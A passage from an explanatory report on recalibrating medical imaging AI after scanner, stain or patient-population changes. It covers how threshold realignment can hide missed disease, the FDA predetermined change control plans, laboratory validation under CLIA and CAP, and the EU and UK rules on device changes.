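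If none of these repairs is enough, developers can retrain the model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* does this with matched images of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. The hospital then has to test the retrained model as a new version.

### A normal flag rate can hide missed disease

Adjusting the threshold until the flag rate looks normal again is the most dangerous way to recalibrate. Suppose the images and the AI stay the same, but the hospital starts taking referrals from a specialist clinic and the disease becomes five times as common. With the scores from the earlier invented example, this adjustment has the following effect.

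| | 1% have the disease | 5% have it, scores unchanged | 5% have it, scores realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients flagged | 3.1% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Diseased patients flagged | 84% | 84% | 57% |
| Diseased patients cleared | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

The flag rate doubled because more patients had the disease. Alignment removes this increase as if it came from a fault in the images, so the workload returns to normal but the AI flags far fewer of the sick patients. Physical colour calibration avoids this risk because it uses no patient data.

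The share of patients the AI clears can also stay steady when the AI gets worse at ranking diseased patients above healthy ones. In the example of the new stain, the AI cleared 15.9% of diseased patients instead of 2.3%, but when 1% of patients had the disease, the share of all patients it cleared rose only from 83.3% to 83.5%. Alignment would therefore correct almost nothing at that threshold.

Continuous alignment also makes the control charts ineffective, because it is designed to hold the flag and no-call rates near their old values. A chart of the aligned results stays flat even when the scanner or patient population changes. To detect these changes, the hospital has to chart the original scores and the size of each correction.

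### Fixing the recalibration rule in advance

Staff who recalibrate after an alarm are under pressure to get the AI working again, and with several methods, thresholds and samples to choose from, they can usually find a combination that looks acceptable. The policy should therefore settle these points beforehand:

- which events allow recalibration, and who must first rule out a change in the patients;
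- the method, with its exact formula, and the number of cases it uses from each device;
- the largest correction allowed before humans take over all reading and the manufacturer investigates;
- the separate cases that will test the result, the limits it must meet, and the number of attempts.

A recalibrated threshold needs a separate test, like the original. A threshold set to miss 1 of 30 MSI slides appears to have a sensitivity of 96.7%, but its average sensitivity on new patients would be about 93.5%. To claim 95% sensitivity, the laboratory would have to test the threshold on 59 further MSI slides with no misses, and the threshold would pass only about one time in nine. The laboratory therefore has to choose a more cautious threshold from the start or claim a lower sensitivity.

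Kelly and colleagues tested their adjusted thresholds on women screened after the adjustment, and this showed that service 2 still exceeded the limit. Recall rates can be checked quickly this way, but measuring sensitivity requires labelled cancers from the changed device. Until the hospital has enough of them, humans should continue to read the cases that the recalibrated AI would clear.

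## Who must approve a change, and on what evidence

A hospital that works out a better threshold may not be free to use it, because the threshold is often part of the product that a regulator authorised. The scanner that made the old threshold unsuitable usually comes from a different company than the AI product.

### Who controls each change

| Change | Who makes it | Who has to agree before the AI acts on patients again |
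|---|---|---|
| AI version or threshold | AI manufacturer | The regulator or certifying body, unless the change is minor or already authorised, and then the hospital |
| Scanner or X-ray software | Equipment manufacturer | The hospital, once the AI manufacturer confirms that it supports the new version |
| Scanner model | Hospital or laboratory, by buying it | The AI manufacturer, which has to add the model to its list, and then the hospital |
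| Stain or reagent | Laboratory | The laboratory, after its own test |
| Patient group | Hospital | The hospital, and the AI manufacturer if the group falls outside the intended use |

Before updating scanner software, the equipment manufacturer checks that people can still diagnose from the images, but it can't test every AI product that other companies sell. The AI manufacturer may not hear about the update. The hospital deals with both companies but may treat the update as routine maintenance. In Aberdeen, researchers traced the jump in recall rates to an X-ray software upgrade only by checking the image headers.

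A list of approved equipment doesn't necessarily close this gap, because it can name a scanner without naming its software version. US rules reproduced in Innolitics' *Radify Triage* require the labelling of triage software to describe compatible imaging hardware, imaging protocols and requirements for input images. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast, which estimates the risk that a breast cancer will spread, lists two scanners with their resolution and file formats but no software versions. A laboratory would therefore still be using a listed scanner after a software update.

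The hospital needs contracts that require the equipment manufacturer to give notice of every update and to install nothing remotely without the hospital's consent. The contracts should also require the AI manufacturer to state which software versions it has tested. Both manufacturers should notify the same named person, who needs the authority to suspend automatic clearing.

### When a US manufacturer needs a new submission

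Most imaging AI reaches the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing FDA that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA (2025) restated this test in its order authorising ArteraAI Prostate, an AI product for prostate cancer.

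A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets FDA authorise such a change in advance. FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under both versions, a plan should have three parts, and FDA staff explained them in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states whether each change will happen automatically or manually, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some sites.
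2. The modification protocol sets out, for each change, how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the pass limits.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the original device.

Comparing every version with the original guards against slow decline, as the similar rule in AEGIS does.

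Plans are optional, and the guidance isn't binding. FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that a device has a plan and, after each change, update the labelling to describe what changed and how the device now performs. Hospitals need that notice because an authorised change can still change the device's scores on their equipment.

If the manufacturer makes a change listed in its plan, uses the listed method and meets the limits, it records the result and needs no new submission. According to the US law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer will need a new submission if the change isn't in the plan or fails its test. FDA's flowchart is slightly less strict, because the manufacturer goes back to the ordinary test of whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, though FDA expects that test to lead to a new submission in most cases.

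### A threshold change under a plan

Suppose a company sells software that moves head CT scans with a possible bleed to the top of a worklist. It flags scans that score above 70. Scans from a new CT scanner model score lower, so the company wants a threshold of 60 for that scanner model. The change affects how many bleeds the software flags, so without a plan the company would almost certainly need a new submission.

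An invented plan could cover the change as follows.

| Part of the plan | What it might specify |
|---|---|
| Description | The company may set the threshold for any listed CT model between 55 and 75, manually and one model at a time |
| Protocol | It tests the new threshold once, on 300 scans with a bleed and 300 without, none of which it used to choose the threshold. The lower 95% confidence limit must be above 85% for sensitivity and above 80% for specificity |
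| Impact assessment | A lower threshold raises more false alarms, which push other patients back in the queue. The company also tests the threshold together with any other change it has made under the plan |

If the software flags 276 of the 300 bleeds at the new threshold, its sensitivity is 92%, with a lower limit of about 88%. If it leaves 261 of the other 300 scans in the ordinary queue, its specificity is 87%, with a lower limit of about 83%. The threshold passes, so the company can release it and update the labelling. If the new model needed a threshold of 50, the plan wouldn't apply.

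The company couldn't use this plan to let the software clear scans without anyone reading them. A planned change has to stay within the device's intended use, and US triage software of this class may only reorder the queue and notify clinicians.

Thresholds set separately at each hospital are harder to fit into a plan. FDA strongly encourages manufacturers to discuss local changes with it before submitting a plan. The protocol would have to specify how many local cases each hospital supplies and what happens if a hospital has too few, which is common when the disease is rare.

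A manufacturer can also test more than one operating point before clearance. Innolitics lists results for a2z-Unified-Triage, which looks for urgent findings on abdominal CT, at a balanced setting and a high-specificity setting. For free air in the abdomen, the balanced setting had a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 88.6%, while the high-specificity setting had 88.4% and 90.8%. The acceptance limit was 80% for each measure. Innolitics also lists a sensitivity of 89.3% at a threshold of 0.3849 for another product, which looks for spinal fractures on chest X-rays. A hospital that changed that threshold could no longer rely on the listed sensitivity.

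### An added scanner under a plan

ArteraAI Breast has a plan for adding scanners without a new submission. Each new scanner must already have FDA clearance, and Artera must put it through the same validation process as the Philips scanner in the original submission. Artera then adds the scanner to the upload screen, sets the software to check the new image headers and, if necessary, converts the file format. Tests must also show that nothing has changed for the existing scanners. Artera then updates the labelling.

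The AI stays locked and uses one cut-off to sort patients into low and high risk. FDA's summary describes a test of that cut-off on the two original scanners, in which three laboratories each scanned 50 samples on both, once a day for five days. The software classed 25 samples as low risk on the Philips scanner and 26 on the Leica, an apparent difference of one patient.

Three patients appear to have changed risk group, assuming that the tables for the two scanners number the samples in the same order, as the closely matching scores suggest. Two moved from high to low risk on the Leica scanner, and one moved from low to high. The Leica scores were lower for 39 of the 50 samples and averaged 1.4 points lower across all 50.

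The flip rate in ordinary patients is probably lower than three in 50, because Artera deliberately included borderline samples. One of the three samples that flipped was also unstable on the Philips scanner alone, with 53% of its scans in the low-risk group. But two of the three flips didn't show up in the group totals, so a plan for adding scanners needs a limit on individual flips as well as on totals. FDA's summary doesn't state the numerical limits a new scanner must meet.

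### Which products have plans

Two well-publicised plans in digital pathology are for image-management systems, which let pathologists view and organise slides. These systems don't score slides, so they have no threshold that a scanner change could affect.

PathAI's AISight Dx received clearance on 26 June 2025, according to Innolitics. By early September, PathAI had used its plan to add two Roche scanners, the VENTANA DP 200 and DP 600 (MLO, *PathAI expands AISight Dx primary diagnosis clearance*, 2025).

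FDA cleared Proscia's Concentriq AP-Dx for use with a Hamamatsu scanner in February 2024. In August 2026, two and a half years later, Proscia (2026) announced a new clearance that added support for a Leica scanner. The new clearance includes a plan for adding further scanners, file formats and displays. Proscia may have applied late, and the new clearance also covered use in the cloud, so the gap doesn't measure FDA's speed.

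The tests in AISight's plan concern human readers. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product requires a clinical study for each new scanner. In the original studies, pathologists read the same cases on screen and under a microscope. The rate of major disagreements with the original diagnosis had to be no more than 4 percentage points higher on screen than under the microscope, at the upper end of the confidence interval.

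For an extra file format from the same scanner, PathAI can compare pixels instead. At least 95% of the colour differences must be below 3 units on a standard scale, where people can just notice a difference of about 1. Pathologists can easily read slides despite differences that small, but a consistent difference across a whole slide could shift an AI's scores. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a scanner approved for its viewing software will suit the AI it runs on the same images.

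For AI that produces its own result, the public record is thinner.

| Product | What it does | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| ArteraAI Prostate and ArteraAI Breast | Estimate risk in patients who already have a cancer diagnosis | Yes, for scanners |
| a2z-Unified-Triage | Prioritises CT scans | Yes, with no details in its summary entry |
| Clarius Prostate AI | Processes images | Yes, with no details in its database entry |
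| DeepHealth ProstateAI | Helps detect suspected cancer | No |

FDA's authorisation of ArteraAI shows that it will accept a predetermined change control plan for scanner changes in AI with a fixed cut-off, although neither product diagnoses or triages. Innolitics lists a2z-Unified-Triage as having a plan, so triage software can have one too. Public examples of a plan that lets a manufacturer move a triage threshold are hard to find. Plans of any kind were rare in July 2025, when MLO counted fewer than 60 devices with one in the 510(k) database.

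FDA's database has a yes-or-no field for whether a device has a plan for changes, as in its entries for Clarius Prostate AI and DeepHealth ProstateAI. A buyer who finds a "yes" should ask the manufacturer which changes the plan covers and what limits each change must meet.

### What a US laboratory has to prove

FDA regulates the manufacturer's product. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the US law on laboratories that test human specimens, govern how a laboratory uses it. CLIA doesn't cover radiology departments.

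The CLIA regulations require a laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test exactly as the manufacturer instructs to verify that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and range of reportable results. If the laboratory modifies the test, it must establish the test's performance itself, including how well the test detects its target and avoids interference.

Using an unlisted scanner or changing a threshold is a modification. The laboratory can then no longer rely on the manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity, and needs enough diseased cases of its own to support every claim it makes. For example, claiming a sensitivity of 95% requires 59 diseased cases with no misses. A small laboratory that can't collect that many should ask the manufacturer to add the scanner to its list, and have humans read slides from that scanner in the meantime.

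The College of American Pathologists (CAP) inspects and accredits laboratories under CLIA. Albert (2025), in CAP's magazine CAP Today, reports that laboratories need to fully validate even a purchased AI tool that FDA has authorised. Nicholas Spies, a member of CAP's AI committee, advises validating these tools at least as rigorously as an ordinary laboratory test, with extra attention to unusual cases, bias and changes in the patient population. The committee planned to submit an AI implementation guide for publication in 2026.

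The University of Texas Medical Branch tested Ibex's prostate software on 318 of its own slides before using it. The software rated 91% of the 104 cancer slides as high probability and the rest as medium. Because it rated none of them low, the test supports a sensitivity of at least 97%. It rated 2 of the 214 benign slides as high probability.

That is good support for using the software as the hospital does. Pathologists still read every slide, and each morning one of them uses the ratings to decide which slides may need extra stains. If the software rated a cancer low, the patient would usually wait about a day longer. The same test would be weak support for leaving low-probability slides unread, since 3 in 100 cancers could be among them.

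Laboratories also have to decide how often to repeat their checks. Matthew Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that the University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on an AI tool that measures stains. The university monitors other tools monthly and aims to retest them against known answers at least every six months. Hanna says the right interval is still unsettled. Laboratories should test after every known change as well as on a schedule, because otherwise a scanner update made the day after a six-monthly test could go unexamined for half a year.

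### Validating the AI on each scanner

In 2026, the Digital Pathology Association published a recommendation statement on putting AI into practice. Allerton (2026) writes in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* that many hospitals use AI without confirming that anyone has validated it for their scanners. Nathan Silberman, the statement's lead author, told Allerton that many organisations also lack consistent guidance on validation, quality assurance and monitoring.

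The statement recommends validating the scanner and the AI separately. The scanner test covers focus, colour, resolution and compression. The AI test compares the software's results with a clinical reference standard. If performance falls, the laboratory can tell whether the images or the algorithm caused the problem. A scanner that passes its own test can still make an AI threshold unreliable, so the AI test has to use images from the scanner the laboratory will use.

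Under the statement, once an AI has passed full validation on one scanner, a concordance study showing that its results agree on another scanner can take the place of a second full validation. Silberman argues that repeating the full validation for each device would cost a great deal and slow adoption without clearly making patients safer.

This is reasonable if the study compares the AI's outcomes case by case and sets a limit for each kind of disagreement. In the earlier invented comparison of two scanners, the AI gave the same outcome for 278 of 300 diseased slides, or 93%, but it cleared 13 diseased slides with the new scanner, up from 6 with the old one. The new scanner would still have met an overall agreement target of 90%. The existing 60-case practice for pathologists who read slides on screen is even less suitable, because it doesn't test the AI at all.

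### European and British rules

In the European Union, a notified body certifies most imaging AI. Mammography software falls under the Medical Device Regulation, and pathology software under a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics. Neither regulation, as adopted in 2017, has a direct counterpart to the US plan.

Whether a change is "significant" matters most for products that still rely on certificates or declarations under the older directives. Most such software can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if its manufacturer meets certain conditions and doesn't significantly change its design or intended purpose. EU guidance generally treats a changed algorithm as a significant change and a bug fix as a minor one. A new threshold that alters which patients the AI clears is hard to describe as a bug fix, so a manufacturer that needs to correct a threshold may first have to certify the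 whole product under the new rules.

For products already certified under the new rules, the manufacturer must tell its notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. The notified body then decides whether to assess the changes. A certified product can use different thresholds at different sites, as Vara's software for clearing mammograms does.

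A hospital also takes a risk if it changes the settings itself. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. Using a setting the manufacturer provides, within the instructions, is much less risky than editing a locked threshold or feeding the AI images from an unsupported scanner.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the American approach. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented for the original assessment. These duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028. A change that the Act exempts may still need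 attention under the device regulations.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain, where either the British UKCA mark or the European CE mark is accepted. In 2023, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published joint principles for change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users, but the principles don't authorise any change. ArteraAI Prostate has UKCA certification, according to HIT Consultant (2025), and AISight Dx has a CE mark for the UK, according to Medical Device Network. FDA's approval of the two products' change control plans applies only in the US, so a new scanner needs a separate assessment under British or European rules.

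NHS organisations must also follow a clinical safety standard for health software, which requires them to assess the hazards of installing and modifying it. In the published examples, Kheiron calculated the new thresholds for Aberdeen, while in London Kelly and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of Google's AI themselves. Neither tool influenced patients' care during these studies, so the studies don't show who would have had to approve the same changes in live use.

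### Strict approval and the cost of delay

The argument for strict approval is that a threshold is easy to get wrong. A manufacturer under pressure from a customer can try several thresholds on a few dozen cases and release the one that looks best. If it sends that threshold to 50 hospitals, the error affects all of them. Missed disease can take years to discover, so the market won't correct the mistake quickly. An outside reviewer can require separate test cases and limits set in advance.

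The argument against strict approval is that a threshold can become unsafe overnight, while approval takes months. The FDA took 121 days to clear Clarius Prostate AI and 159 days to clear DeepHealth ProstateAI. Those were new products, and a threshold change might go faster. But if the AI kept clearing cases at the old threshold during the review, strict approval would prolong the harm it is meant to prevent.

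The hospital can avoid that harm because it doesn't need a regulator's permission to stop using the AI and have humans read everything. Delay then means more reading for staff. In the invented service with 400 cases a day and one human reader, full review adds 300 readings a day. Over 121 days, or about 86 working days, that comes to 25,800 readings. At the 67 seconds that radiologists took in PRAIM, this extra work would take about 480 hours. A service without those hours would build up a backlog, and its patients would wait longer.

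A plan can reduce this burden by setting different rules for lowering and raising a clearing threshold. It could let the manufacturer lower the threshold as soon as monitoring shows a problem, because the AI would then clear fewer patients and send more to human readers. The manufacturer could raise it again only after a full test on separate cases. The plan would still need to limit no-calls, because too many would overwhelm the readers. If the AI ranks cases much less accurately on the new images, the plan should require the manufacturer to suspend clearing, because no threshold will restore the old performance.
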